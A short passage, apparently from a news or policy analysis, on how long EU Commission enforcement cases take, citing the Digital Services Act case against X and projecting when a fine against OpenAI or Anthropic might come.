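Without such a settlement, a case could last for years. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At the same pace, a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028.
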